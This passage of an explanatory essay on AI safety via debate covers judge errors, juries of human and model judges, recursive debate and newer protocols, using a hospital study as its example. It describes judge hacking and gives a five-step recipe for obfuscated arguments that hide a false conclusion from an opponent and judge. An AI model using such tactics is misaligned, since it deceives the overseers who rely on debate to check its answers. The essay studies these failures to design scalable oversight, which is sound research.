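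Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist, as researchers have proposed for courtrooms. The judge would rate the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections separately before choosing a winner. They report that such measures have made judges more consistent with one another. But judges who agree can all be making the same mistake, so greater consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. None of these studies tested a checklist on AI debates.

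### What this does to the central bet

Debate can tolerate a judge who makes mistakes at random. If the official misreads three transcripts in ten at random, an honest debater still wins 70% of the time, and no lie does better than 30%. Training on many of her verdicts would still favour honesty, although it would take longer. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because a debater can exploit them. If she accepts a certain kind of lie more than half the time, a debater that finds it can win most debates by repeating it, and training on more of her verdicts will reinforce it. Researchers call winning this way judge hacking.

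The results from the detective stories give a rough idea of when a debater's style would matter. When the style moved from the opponent to the first speaker, the first speaker's odds of winning rose from 1:1 to about 2:1. If that effect is split evenly between the two sides, the style multiplied its user's odds by about 1.4. If it has the same effect elsewhere and only the liar uses it, an honest debater who would otherwise win 60% of the time wins about 51%, losing nearly all of the truth's advantage. One who would otherwise win 88% of the time, about the accuracy of Khan and colleagues' human judges, still wins 84%. A weakness of this size threatens debate mainly where the truth was only slightly easier to argue for. A stronger trick, or several at once, would threaten it more widely.

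An honest debater could use the style too. Liu and colleagues did not test debates in which both sides used it, but the advantage might largely cancel out. The verdicts would then be about as accurate as before, and the arguments would be longer and harder to read. Training would also reward honest debaters for rhetorical tricks, even though it is meant to teach honesty.

False beliefs about the subject are harder to cancel, because they favour one answer. If the official wrongly thinks that hospitals with messy records always exaggerate admissions, only the debater defending the dropped hospital benefits. The honest debater has to change the official's mind about the records before it can win the argument about the study. In experiments by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro's team, debate moved people with false beliefs towards the truth on average, which offers some hope. But the advisers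 in those experiments did not try to find out what the judge believed and exploit it. Rahman and colleagues did tell the advisers about the personas of some model judges, and accuracy barely changed, from 77.3% to 78.5%. A debater trained on thousands of verdicts from the same judge might use that information much more effectively.

Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the 2018 proposal, took up the problem in 2025 when he listed cognitive science research areas for the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites that list and argues that human judgment can become a more reliable training signal only if researchers understand its limitations and how to reduce them. This shifts the emphasis from the 2018 paper's central claim, because it makes debate's success depend as much on facts about people as on facts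 about arguments.

### Whether a jury would help

One response is to use several judges. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds in 2026 that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce this risk. A simple calculation shows why diversity matters. Suppose that jurors vote independently, each has the same chance of being right, and the majority decides.

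| Invented example: chance that each juror is right | One juror | Three jurors | Seven jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 71% |
| 45% | 45% | 43% | 39% |

Adding jurors corrects individual mistakes when jurors are usually right, but it makes a wrong verdict more likely when the same trick works on most of them. A diverse jury is supposed to make such a trick harder to find. If one juror has a 45% chance of being right and the other two have chances of 65% and 70%, the majority is right 65% of the time, so the debater gains much less from having found the first juror's weakness.

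Carro's team tested several kinds of panel. For people, they combined existing individual judgments into group votes. The majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%, the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with people. Both increases after the debate were significant.

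Most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the vote. People from the same pool, judging individually, were right 61% of the time after debate, so majority voting added about one percentage point and weighting by confidence added about four. Three independent jurors with that accuracy should have reached about 67% by simple majority. The shortfall could mean that people made the same mistakes, but it could also be chance, since the percentages imply only about 72 groups.

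Discussion did not help people either. Among judges who talked for three to ten minutes after the debate, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Among people who discussed the question with two models, each assigned to argue for one of the statements, it went from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

The model panels provide the only direct evidence about diversity. In the uniform panels, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, and the researchers instructed some copies to hold the true general belief and the rest the false one. In panels of three, majority voting after the debate scored 53.8%. The researchers gave half the panels a majority with the false belief, so a vote was bound to score close to 50% unless the debate changed many minds. Increasing the panel to seven made no significant difference. The paper attributes to Voudouris and colleagues the prediction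 that a larger jury cannot correct a bias most of its members share, and both results fit that prediction.

When the uniform panels had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The copies mostly gave in to the majority. In the discussion after the debate, 54% of those in the minority switched sides, compared with 5% of those in the majority. In panels that did not need to agree, copies in the minority gave up right answers 25.8% of the time and wrong answers 17.7% of the time. The paper suggests that wrong answers may be more persuasive, which would count against the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It also suggests that copies with the false belief may instead have committed to it more strongly.

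The diverse panels used judges from five different models and gave them different personas. With seven judges, discussion raised the diverse panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% but slightly lowered that of the uniform panels. Minority judges who were right also held out more often than those who were wrong. With three judges, the advantage of diversity was smaller and could have been due to chance.

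This partly supports the argument for diverse juries. The diverse panels differed from the uniform ones in both models and personas, so it is unclear which difference helped. The researchers did not test voting in diverse panels, although voting had done better than discussion in the uniform ones. They also did not vary the diversity of the human groups. Most importantly, the debaters argued for fixed statements and did not look for arguments that would fool the panel. The researchers acknowledge that their results are about average debates, whereas Voudouris and colleagues consider the worst case crucial. A jury that does well against ordinary debaters might still share a weakness that a determined debater could find.

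For the hospital study, the official could ask an outside statistician, a nurse who has worked on home visits and an auditor with no stake in the programme to read the same transcript. Before hearing from the others, each should write down a verdict, a confidence level and the line of code or table that decided it. The authority then has three separate judgments and can see whether they rest on different evidence or on the same persuasive paragraph. If the three talk first, the least confident may follow the majority, and the authority won't be able to tell how many of them the debate convinced.

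## How a long argument can hide its flaw

In the experiments so far, the honest debater usually knew what was wrong with the other side's case, and the difficulty was getting the judge to see it. When an argument is long enough, though, the honest debater may know the conclusion is false and still be unable to find the mistake. This problem arises in recursive debate, which researchers designed for arguments far too long for any judge to read.

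### One path through a tree

Recursive debate works like this:

1. One debater states a claim and splits it into sub-claims that together imply it.
2. The opponent picks a sub-claim that it says is false.
3. The first debater splits that sub-claim in the same way, and the opponent picks again.
4. When the remaining sub-claim is small enough, the judge checks it. The first debater wins if it is true, and the opponent wins if it is false.

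Written out in full, the argument would look like a tree, with the main claim at the top and the smallest sub-claims, the leaves, at the bottom. The judge sees only the path from the top to one leaf. If every claim splits into eight and the debate runs for four levels, the tree has 4,096 leaves and the judge checks one of them.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. A model submits a large change to a program, and a second model objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, which relies on a library of ready-made code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second answers that the live system runs a different version. The judge can settle the dispute by looking up the version number,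 without understanding the rest of the change.

The health authority could do the same with the study's code. Suppose the debaters disagree about what the four thousand lines produce from the hospital records. The defence states what the patient table looks like after line 2,000. If the opponent agrees, the error must come later, and if not, it must come earlier. After about twelve halvings, the official needs to check only one line, where the debaters agree on what goes in but not on what comes out.

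### What perfect debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues asked how much a judge of modest ability could settle this way. They modelled the judge as a computer program that has to finish in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Three classes of problem from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, describe the answer:

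- **P** contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, such as finding the shortest route between two towns on a map.
- **NP** contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes far longer. Filling in a very large sudoku is an example.
- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. An example is working out which player can force a win in Go, on a board of any size, when the game has a limit on the number of moves.

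Each class contains the one before it. Most computer scientists believe that each is also larger than the one before, but nobody has proved it.

In the table, *H* is the judge, *q* is the question, *x* is Alice's statement and *y* is Bob's reply. Alice argues that the answer is yes.

| What the judge hears | The answer is yes if | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | *H*(*q*) says yes | P |
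| One statement | some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) say yes | NP |
| A statement and a reply | some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) say yes for every *y* | one level above NP |
| A number of turns that grows with the question | the same pattern continues through all the turns | PSPACE |

In a debate with a single reply, Alice wins if there is some opening statement that holds up against every reply Bob could make. Each further turn adds another "some" or "every". An older theorem shows that every problem in PSPACE can take this form with a polynomial number of turns, so a debate between perfect players can settle any of them. The same judge could settle only problems in P when working alone, and only problems in NP with one adviser.

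One of the paper's examples is counting primes, the whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose Alice claims there are 26, with 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. Bob knows the 15 is right, so he disputes the 11. Alice then claims 6 from 51 to 75 and 5 from 76 to 100, and Bob disputes the 5. After a few more rounds, she has to claim that a specific number, such as 91, is prime. The judge checks that her figures add up at each step, and at the end sees that 91 is 7 × 13. Because each round halves the range, a dispute about the primes up to a trillion would take only about forty rounds.

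The judge needs to read only part of the exchange. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, shows that the number of bits she has to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. About 23 bits are enough for a calculation that a circuit of a million logic gates could perform.

### A debater who always knows where to look

These results limit the judge's work but not the debaters'. To choose the right half in the prime-counting game, Bob has to know how many primes each half contains. That is easy for numbers up to 100, but for numbers of up to about sixty digits, the best counting method Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 40,000 years at a billion billion steps a second.

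Irving and colleagues gave the debaters unlimited computing power and called the result an analogy, since they did not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) identifies the step that depends on this assumption. The opponent has to find the false sub-claim, which can be much harder than writing the sub-claims was for the first debater. An opponent with unlimited computing power can find it anyway, but a real opponent may not be able to.

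Recursive debate should work well for the dispute over the study's code, because the opponent can run the program and find the first wrong line. The opponent has no similar way to test whether the agent was right to distrust one hospital's records.

### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano continued the physics debates of Barnes and colleagues, and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that debates between people run into trouble because finding the flaw in an argument can be harder than writing the argument. Structured rounds and cross-examination had dealt with evasion and shifting definitions, but a dishonest debater could still build an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that an equally expert opponent can't locate.

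Their recipe has five steps:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Find a related sub-claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure the sub-claim would really help your case if the judge accepted it, and that it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
4. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that it implies your answer.
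5. Defend each of those two steps in the same way, with new sub-claims.

A dishonest debater can hide a false conclusion *F* behind any statement *A* that nobody in the debate can settle. The debater claims "*A* is true" and "if *A* is true, then *F* is true". Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if *A* is false and the second if *A* is true. The opponent knows that one is wrong but has only an even chance of picking the right one. The debater can then split each claim again using another statement that nobody can settle, which gives four claims, still with only one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and each has about one chance in a thousand of being the false one.

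In the hospital debate, the defence might claim that the dropped hospital recorded planned admissions as emergencies, and that if it did, the 12 percent reduction stands. Suppose the opponent has ambulance records from all eleven hospitals that convince it admissions never fell. The opponent then knows that at least one of the two claims is false, but neither side knows how the dropped hospital coded admissions three years ago.

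The opponent is confident for reasons that have little to do with the argument it has to rebut. For example, a physicist may see at once that an iceberg puzzle comes down to the conservation of some quantity, while the dishonest argument goes through a dozen forces and pressures that she never needed to consider. She can tell that the conclusion is wrong, but her shortcut doesn't show her which pressure the argument gets wrong. Barnes and Christiano warn that an expert may be able to settle a question quickly with concepts that don't help her find the flaw in an argument that uses different ones.

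As far as the team could tell, they could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying, including those about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Nothing at the early branches indicated which half of the tree contained the mistake, and the only easy way the team saw to find it was to check every step.

The evidence is informal. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Barnes and Christiano also say that the tactic is less clearly useful in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater has easier ways to confuse the judge. But people may not be naturally good at building such arguments, and a model that has learned from many thousands of debates could be better at it.

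### An objection that fits every long argument

The honest debater can tell the judge that a long argument must have a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct.

Whether a complicated argument is honest or dishonest, the judge hears one side say that it contains so little error that she should trust it, and the other say that some step is probably wrong, without being able to say which. If she checks steps at random, she finds that every step she checks is right in the honest argument and almost every one is right in the dishonest argument. If one claim among 1,024 is false, she could check a hundred and still find nothing wrong nine times in ten.

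If the judge accepts an objection that doesn't identify a specific error, she has to reject every long argument, including the sound ones. If she doesn't accept it, anyone who can write a long enough argument can win with a false conclusion.

In the story experiments, the opponent could search the whole text, so its failure to dispute a claim was useful evidence that the claim was true. If the opponent finds no flaw in an obfuscated argument, the judge has much less reason to trust the argument, because the opponent would probably have missed a flaw even if there were one.

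A judge cannot identify the dishonest argument by its length alone. Barnes and Christiano also drew trees for honest arguments, and these quickly became long too. One had about thirty claims with less than half the tree expanded. The two debaters' estimates for a leaf differed by at most about four percentage points, with the honest debater close to 100% and the dishonest one at 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a leaf to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

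When every step of an argument has to hold, small differences in how likely each step is to be right matter. If thirty independent steps are each 99.9% likely to be right, the whole argument is about 97% likely to be right. If each step is 96% likely to be right, the whole argument is only about 29% likely to be right. A judge who can't tell 99.9% from 96% on any one step therefore can't tell a strong argument from a weak one.

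Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify with that power. Debaters who work in polynomial time can support only conclusions in a complexity class called MA, which contains problems for which one adviser writes a proof and a fast judge, who may make random choices, checks it. MA is close to NP, the class that a single adviser could already reach in the 2018 analysis, so most of the promised gain disappears. Debate might still help people verify arguments too long for them to read, as long as those arguments are small compared with the computation used to train the debaters.

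### A number with no divisor in sight

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a number theory example that Barnes and Christiano had also used. In a small version, Alice claims that 8,051 is prime, but it equals 83 × 97.

A number that isn't prime must have a divisor, other than 1, no larger than its square root, which for 8,051 is just under 90. So Alice can defend her claim that 8,051 is prime by saying that no number from 2 to 89 divides it. She splits these 88 numbers into eight ranges of eleven, from 2–12 and 13–23 up to 79–89, and claims that none of them contains a divisor. The first seven sub-claims are true, but the last is false because 83 divides 8,051.

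With a number this small, Bob can easily find the error. He can try all 88 numbers in a few minutes, or he may notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which factors as (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). He then picks the last range, and the judge divides 8,051 by 83.

Bob can quickly show that a number hundreds of digits long isn't prime, but he has no practical way of finding a divisor. A test for primes doesn't have to look for divisors. If an odd number *n* is prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by *n* always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by 8,051 leaves 2,274, so 8,051 cannot be prime, but the remainder doesn't reveal its divisors, 83 and 97. A computer can find the remainder with about a dozen squarings, without writing out the huge power. Some numbers that aren't prime pass this simple test, so programs use a refinement called the Miller-Rabin test.

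Nobody knows a comparably fast method for finding the divisors on a non-quantum computer. RSA encryption relies on this. Its users publish the product of two large random primes, trusting that nobody can recover the primes. If Alice claims that such a number is prime and splits the possible divisors into eight ranges, both debaters can run the test and know that she is wrong, but neither knows which range contains the divisor.

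Bob can only guess. If the divisor is equally likely to be in any of the eight ranges, he picks the right one with probability 1/8. Alice then splits that range into eight, and he has to guess again:

| Levels of splitting | Ranges at the bottom | Chance that random choices reach the false one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 in 8 |
| 2 | 64 | 1 in 64 |
| 3 | 512 | 1 in 512 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 1 in 4,096 |

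With four levels, Bob would need about 2,800 separate debates for an even chance of exposing the lie. This saves little work compared with checking all 4,096 ranges, so following a single path no longer has much advantage. A real RSA number would need hundreds of levels before a range became small enough to search.

The odds are so poor because Alice's claim requires every sub-claim to be true, so she can defend a false claim by misstating just one. Li and colleagues note that a single decisive mistake is much easier to hide in this kind of argument than in one that needs only a majority of its sub-claims to be true. To fake a comfortable majority, a liar has to misstate many sub-claims, and a random check is more likely to hit one.

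The example simplifies several things. It has exactly one false step, while a bad study may have several related errors. Bob is certain that Alice is wrong, while a real expert might be only 90% sure. The judge can settle the last step beyond doubt by dividing. The example also assumes that each range is equally likely to contain the divisor, but Alice would have to choose the ranges carefully to make that true. People usually choose RSA primes of about the same length, so Bob would look among the largest possible divisors first. Barnes and Christiano's version avoids this by having the dishonest debater split the range at a point where the divisor is equally likely to be on either side.

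The example also makes Alice's tactic look more suspicious than it would in practice. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect the tactic to work in a real debate, because Bob could explain that mathematicians can check the proof behind the prime test, but nobody can search Alice's ranges. The judge would then have good reason to treat the lack of a known error differently in the two cases. They consider the physics arguments the harder problem because the honest and dishonest cases look alike there.

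### Informal replies

The honest debater could respond by claiming that its opponent has built an obfuscated argument, and the judge could decide whether that is true before considering the details. This could work for the RSA number, where the honest debater can give a reason that the judge can follow. In physics, the only reason may be that someone who has solved hundreds of problems feels that one approach makes things messy and another keeps them simple. Barnes and Christiano worry that an expert can't justify that feeling to a novice step by step, even if it is reliable. Debate is best suited to knowledge that comes from explicit reasoning rather than experience.

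The rules could also require each debater to give the reasons that actually led it to its answer. An obfuscated argument would fail this test because its author chose the sub-claims to be hard to settle. But an honest expert who relied on intuition also has to construct a different argument for the judge, and that argument may be just as long and unfamiliar.

The official could instead refuse to rely on any argument in which dozens of steps all have to be right. This would protect her from the tactic, but she would also reject some sound studies. That is reasonable if the agent can find an argument that doesn't need every step to be right, for example by showing that the 12 percent figure barely changes whichever hospital is left out. If no such argument exists, she has to decide without the agent's help.

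A reader of *Debate update* proposed that both debaters write out their whole argument before the debate, in language the judge can understand. During the debate, each could quote the other's text and point out contradictions or missing support. According to the reply, this works and is close to how debate would probably run in practice. However, it covers only arguments short enough to write down in full. A model trained to imitate a human checker could also read every line of such an argument, without having to find a clever path through a tree of arguments.

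This is useful for the hospital study. A model can easily read 140 pages and four thousand lines of code, and the authority should have one do so. But some steps are hard to check because their full justification isn't in the study. For example, the claim "This hospital's records are unreliable" may summarize patterns that the agent learned from millions of other records, and an explanation that the official could check might be many times longer than the study.

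*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores another reply. When Alice claims to know that no range contains a divisor, Bob tests whether she could know this. He multiplies two large primes and asks a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate whether the product has a divisor in a particular range. Bob knows the answer because he chose the primes. If the copy gets it wrong, he can continue the debate on his own question and win. Otherwise, he has to go back and dispute one of Alice's original steps. The post's term for Bob's hidden knowledge is a "trapdoor".

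This only works if Bob can make a question that looks exactly like Alice's and whose answer he already knows. The post gives a case where he can't, using a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the output. If the question asks for an input that produces one fixed kind of output, Bob would first have to find such an input himself, which is the hard problem he needs to avoid. He can avoid it if the question may name any output as its target, because he can then choose an input first and calculate the output from it. So small differences between problems can decide whether the method is available.

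Another objection, from a commenter, was that the copy might answer "I don't know". Bob would then have to show that his question was no harder than Alice's for her copy's ignorance to count against her original claim. According to the reply, the researchers did not know how to define that similarity in difficulty in a useful way.

The health authority could try a version of this. The opponent would take records from a hospital that everyone trusts, plant a fault that it could later reveal, and ask a fresh copy of the agent whether the records were reliable. If the copy approved them, the official would have a reason to doubt the agent's judgment about the eleventh hospital. If the copy caught the fault, she would learn less, since planted faults may be easier to recognise than natural ones.

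Comments on the 2024 post also suggest giving the opponent more computing time. Many arguments are weak only because their author stopped looking too soon, as when someone names the best holiday destination after an hour's search. If the answer changes when the opponent gets ten times as long, the original argument was weak. Factoring is different because almost nothing Bob learns along the way helps until he finds a divisor. One commenter hopes that cases like this are rare, and that in most subjects a lie spread over many steps would soon contradict itself. The physics debates are a reason for caution, although nobody tested whether those opponents would find the flaw with much more time. The official can try this by giving the opponent another week with the study. If it comes back with a specific line or record, she has something to check. If it is still sure that the study is wrong but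 can't say where, she is no better able to judge the objection than before.

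## Debate rules designed against hidden flaws

Under the original rules of recursive debate, an opponent who knows that an argument is false but can't find the false step will usually lose. Researchers have since written three sets of rules meant to fix this, each with a proof that an honest debater wins under stated conditions. In the proofs, Alice defends an answer and Bob attacks it. The proofs treat human judgment as an oracle that can answer any small question and whose answers count as correct, so they don't cover a judge with weaknesses that a debater could exploit.

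### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that honest debaters have unlimited computing power. In its version, the honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem would take, and still beats a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. The debate is called doubly efficient because the judge also does little work.

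Their example is a language model that drafts legal contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, but no expert can read a whole contract each time the model needs feedback in training. In its simplest form, a debate about the contract works like this:

1. Everyone agrees on a procedure for checking a contract, such as questions to ask about each clause and a rule for combining the answers.
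2. Alice carries out the whole procedure in writing, predicting how a person would answer each question.
3. Bob carries it out too, and points to a step that Alice got wrong.
4. A person checks that one step.

Each line of Alice's argument has to be one that a person could check, so she can't rely on a statement that nobody can settle. Bob can redo every step himself, so he can find a false one. When Alice claimed that 8,051 was prime, she could say that a whole range of numbers contained no divisor. Under these rules, she would have to write out every division, and Bob would catch the wrong one. For a number hundreds of digits long, the list would be too long to write, so she would have no argument to offer. The honest side could still write out the fast test that shows the number isn't prime.

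The number of human judgments stays fixed however long the contract is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the result to human answers that vary at random. The honest side then wins more often than chance by a fixed margin, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes the outcome more reliable. The researchers also checked the main theorem for this case in Lean.

People judge these debates only during training. Afterwards, the models still debate, but the user (here, the official) would trust Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

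The main limitation is that the models must be able to write down reasoning that a person could confirm, given enough time. The agent can do this for much of the hospital study, since it can show how it merged each record and fitted each model. It could also write down a rule for excluding hospitals and apply it line by line. But it may not be able to write down the learned patterns that made it distrust the eleventh hospital.

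The debaters also lose the main advantage of recursive debate, which is that they only have to expand the disputed part of the argument. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that a coding model would then have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance.

### How little the judge has to read

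The judge can leave almost all of this writing unread. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit her reading to about 23 bits for a circuit with a million logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes 20 bits, and Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, which take three more. She only has to check that these values are consistent. Doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit to her reading.

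The same method can shorten the judge's reasoning. If deciding who won a debate takes a long calculation, Alice writes out that calculation too, and Bob points to an error in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this method to prove that the amount the judge must read grows just as slowly for every problem that perfect debaters can settle before a judge limited to polynomial time.

The judge also provably can't do much better. If every bit of a million-bit question matters to the answer, she needs to read about 20 bits, and choosing at random where to look could save her only about three.

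These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and the researchers leave open whether the results hold for debaters with less. Bits are also a poor measure of human effort, because the official could check a logic gate in seconds but might need an afternoon to decide whether a hospital's records are reliable.

### Giving odds instead of naming the false step

Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, goes back to splitting claims into sub-claims. Bob now says how likely each sub-claim is to be true, rather than having to say which one is false, and Alice has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong.

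1. Alice states her answer, and Bob gives his probability that the claim in question is true. Alice receives a small reward to the extent that his estimate agrees with her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
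4. A program works out what these probabilities imply about the original claim and compares the result with Bob's earlier estimate. Alice gains if the two differ in the direction she named and loses if they differ in the other direction.
5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and the debate continues with it in the same way.
6. At the end, a person judges the last sub-claim. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from that verdict, and in which direction.

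The challenge step is step 4, where the program makes its comparison. Bob can't dismiss Alice's main claim and then call each of her supporting claims probable unless he can explain how they could be probable separately and still fail together.

At one level of Alice's false argument that a large number is prime, neither debater knows which of eight ranges contains the divisor. Bob gives Alice's main claim a probability of zero and each sub-claim, that a particular range contains no divisor, a probability of 7/8. These probabilities are consistent because he adds that exactly one of the eight sub-claims is false. If he had treated the sub-claims as independent, they would have implied a 34% chance that the number was prime, and Alice could have exploited the contradiction.

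Alice now has to pick a range and challenge Bob's 7/8. If she says it is too low, she gains 1/8 when the range contains no divisor and loses 7/8 when it does. The range contains no divisor seven times in eight, so her average gain is 7/8 × 1/8 − 1/8 × 7/8 = 0. Her average gain could be positive only if she knew more than Bob about where the divisor was.

In the hospital debate, the opponent could say, without having to name the bad steps, that each of forty data-cleaning steps has a 95% chance of being right, so about two are probably wrong. The defence would then have to find a step for which 95% was clearly the wrong figure.

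### When a sound argument is too fragile

Bob can use the same tactic dishonestly. Suppose Alice's argument is correct but depends on all 100 of its sub-claims being true. Bob gives each sub-claim a 99% probability of being true and says that exactly one is false. This implies that her conclusion is certainly false, but his estimate for any single sub-claim is off by only one percentage point, so Alice gains almost nothing by exposing the error.

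Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable, which they measure with a number, ρ. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. For 100 sub-claims that all have to hold, ρ is 100. Their example with a lower ρ is the claim that most studies of a drug find that it works, when two thirds of them do. To make that conclusion certainly false, Bob has to give the studies that found the drug works an average probability of no more than about 75% of having found this. Alice can then pick one that he has underrated by at least 25 points, so ρ is 4.

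The rewards also grow by a factor of ρ from one round to the next. This deters Bob from lying early and then moving gradually towards the truth, losing only a little at each consistency check. With ρ at 4 and three levels of splitting, each percentage point of error in Bob's first estimate reduces Alice's opening reward by 1/256 of a point, but loses Bob at least 1/64 of a point later.

Alice can lose even when she is right if she knows only a fragile argument. The researchers accepted this because their rules can't distinguish true fragile arguments from false ones. Fragility never helps Alice when she is dishonest. An honest Alice needs only one stable argument, but she must know the answer to every sub-claim in it.

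The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions. For any fixed strategy of hers, there is a Bob who uses more computation than she does, but not vastly more, and whose probabilities she can't tell from the truth on average. To prove this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. They look for a test within Alice's abilities that distinguishes his probabilities from the correct answers. If they find one, they adjust the probabilities and look again, and they show that this must stop after a limited number of adjustments. The procedure proves that a good enough Bob exists, but nobody could run it to build one, because it needs the correct answers.

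If training reaches the right equilibrium, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly, but the conditions are demanding. With ρ at 4 and three levels, the theorem guarantees that she is right more than 95% of the time only if stability fails on at most about one question in 25,600 and she fails to answer her own sub-claims no more often than that. The theorem gives sufficient conditions, so training might also work under weaker ones.

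The official has one study, and it could be among the exceptions. Even if Bob's probabilities are right on average across a thousand hospital studies, they could be badly wrong for hers.

The amount of computation required also limits how many sub-claims Alice can use at once. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where *q* is the number of sub-claims in each split. This factor is about 17 million for eight sub-claims and a 90-digit number for 99. The proof therefore offers no practical guarantee for a survey of 99 drug studies, even if the survey is perfectly stable.

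The original 2025 proof defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one sub-claim given the others, and the main theorem didn't hold with that definition. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are co-authors on the 2026 version.

### Picking a sub-claim at random

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol that handles the same class of problems. Li and colleagues present it in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Their example, which is close to the hospital study, is an AI agent carrying out a project in quantitative social science. The debaters disagree about whether one of the agent's statistical assumptions is justified. Everyone has agreed to accept the assumption if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it.

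1. Alice lists the sub-claims, here one for each paper, and says which are true. By the agreed rule, her list has to imply her conclusion.
2. Bob works out how easily errors in the list could overturn the conclusion. If it depends too heavily on too few sub-claims, Alice loses immediately.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, and Alice has to support what she said about it in the same way.
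4. After a fixed number of levels, a person checks the last sub-claim. Alice loses if she misstated it.

Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them support the assumption. If she is wrong that a majority support it, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random then has at least a 17 in 66 chance of finding an error, slightly more than a quarter, even if Bob has no idea which papers she is wrong about.

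If a debater says that exactly 50 papers support a claim, a single error makes that conclusion false, and checking one paper at random may reveal the error only one time in 50. The table shows how this chance changes with the size of the majority.

| What Alice claims about the 99 papers | Fewest errors if her conclusion is false | Chance that one random check finds an error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 support it | 1 | at least 2% |
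| 55 support it | 6 | at least 11% |
| 66 support it | 17 | at least 26% |
| 80 support it | 31 | at least 39% |
| All 99 support it | 50 | at least 51% |
| All 99 support it, and the rule requires all 99 | 1 | at least 1% |

The last two rows contain the same evidence, but under the rule that requires all 99, each added paper makes a false one harder to find.

Sub-claims often differ in importance, so Bob doesn't always choose among them evenly. He gives each one a weight so that any set of errors big enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, while keeping the sum of all the weights as small as possible. That sum is called the fractional block sensitivity, and it equals ρ in prover-estimator debate. If Bob picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking an error.

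Suppose the defence justifies dropping the eleventh hospital by saying that the hospital changed its admission codes during the study and that at least two of three audits found serious errors. The defence claims that all three did. The justification fails if the codes did not change or if at least two of the audits are misreported. Bob gives the code change a weight of 1 and each audit a weight of ½, for a total of 2.5, so he checks the code change 40% of the time and each audit 20% of the time. Whichever way the justification fails, he has at least a 40% chance of picking an error.

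Each further level of splitting reduces the chance that a debate reaches an error a person can see. If every level has at least a one-in-four chance of leading from a false claim to a false sub-claim, the chance over three levels is at least 1 in 64. At that minimum, a single debate would usually miss the error, but about 293 independent runs would detect a false claim 99% of the time. A full three-level tree with 99 sub-claims at each split would have 970,299 end claims. If each level instead relies on 50 of 99 papers, the guaranteed chance falls to 1 in 125,000, and the same reliability could take about 576,000 runs.

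At ten minutes each, even 293 runs would take the official about 49 hours, and they would be enough only if she made no mistakes. If she wrongly rejected 1% of true end claims, a completely honest Alice would have about a 95% chance of losing at least one run. The authority would therefore have to count losses instead of treating one as proof of a lie, and it would need more runs to distinguish lies from the official's errors.

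### Honesty against every opponent

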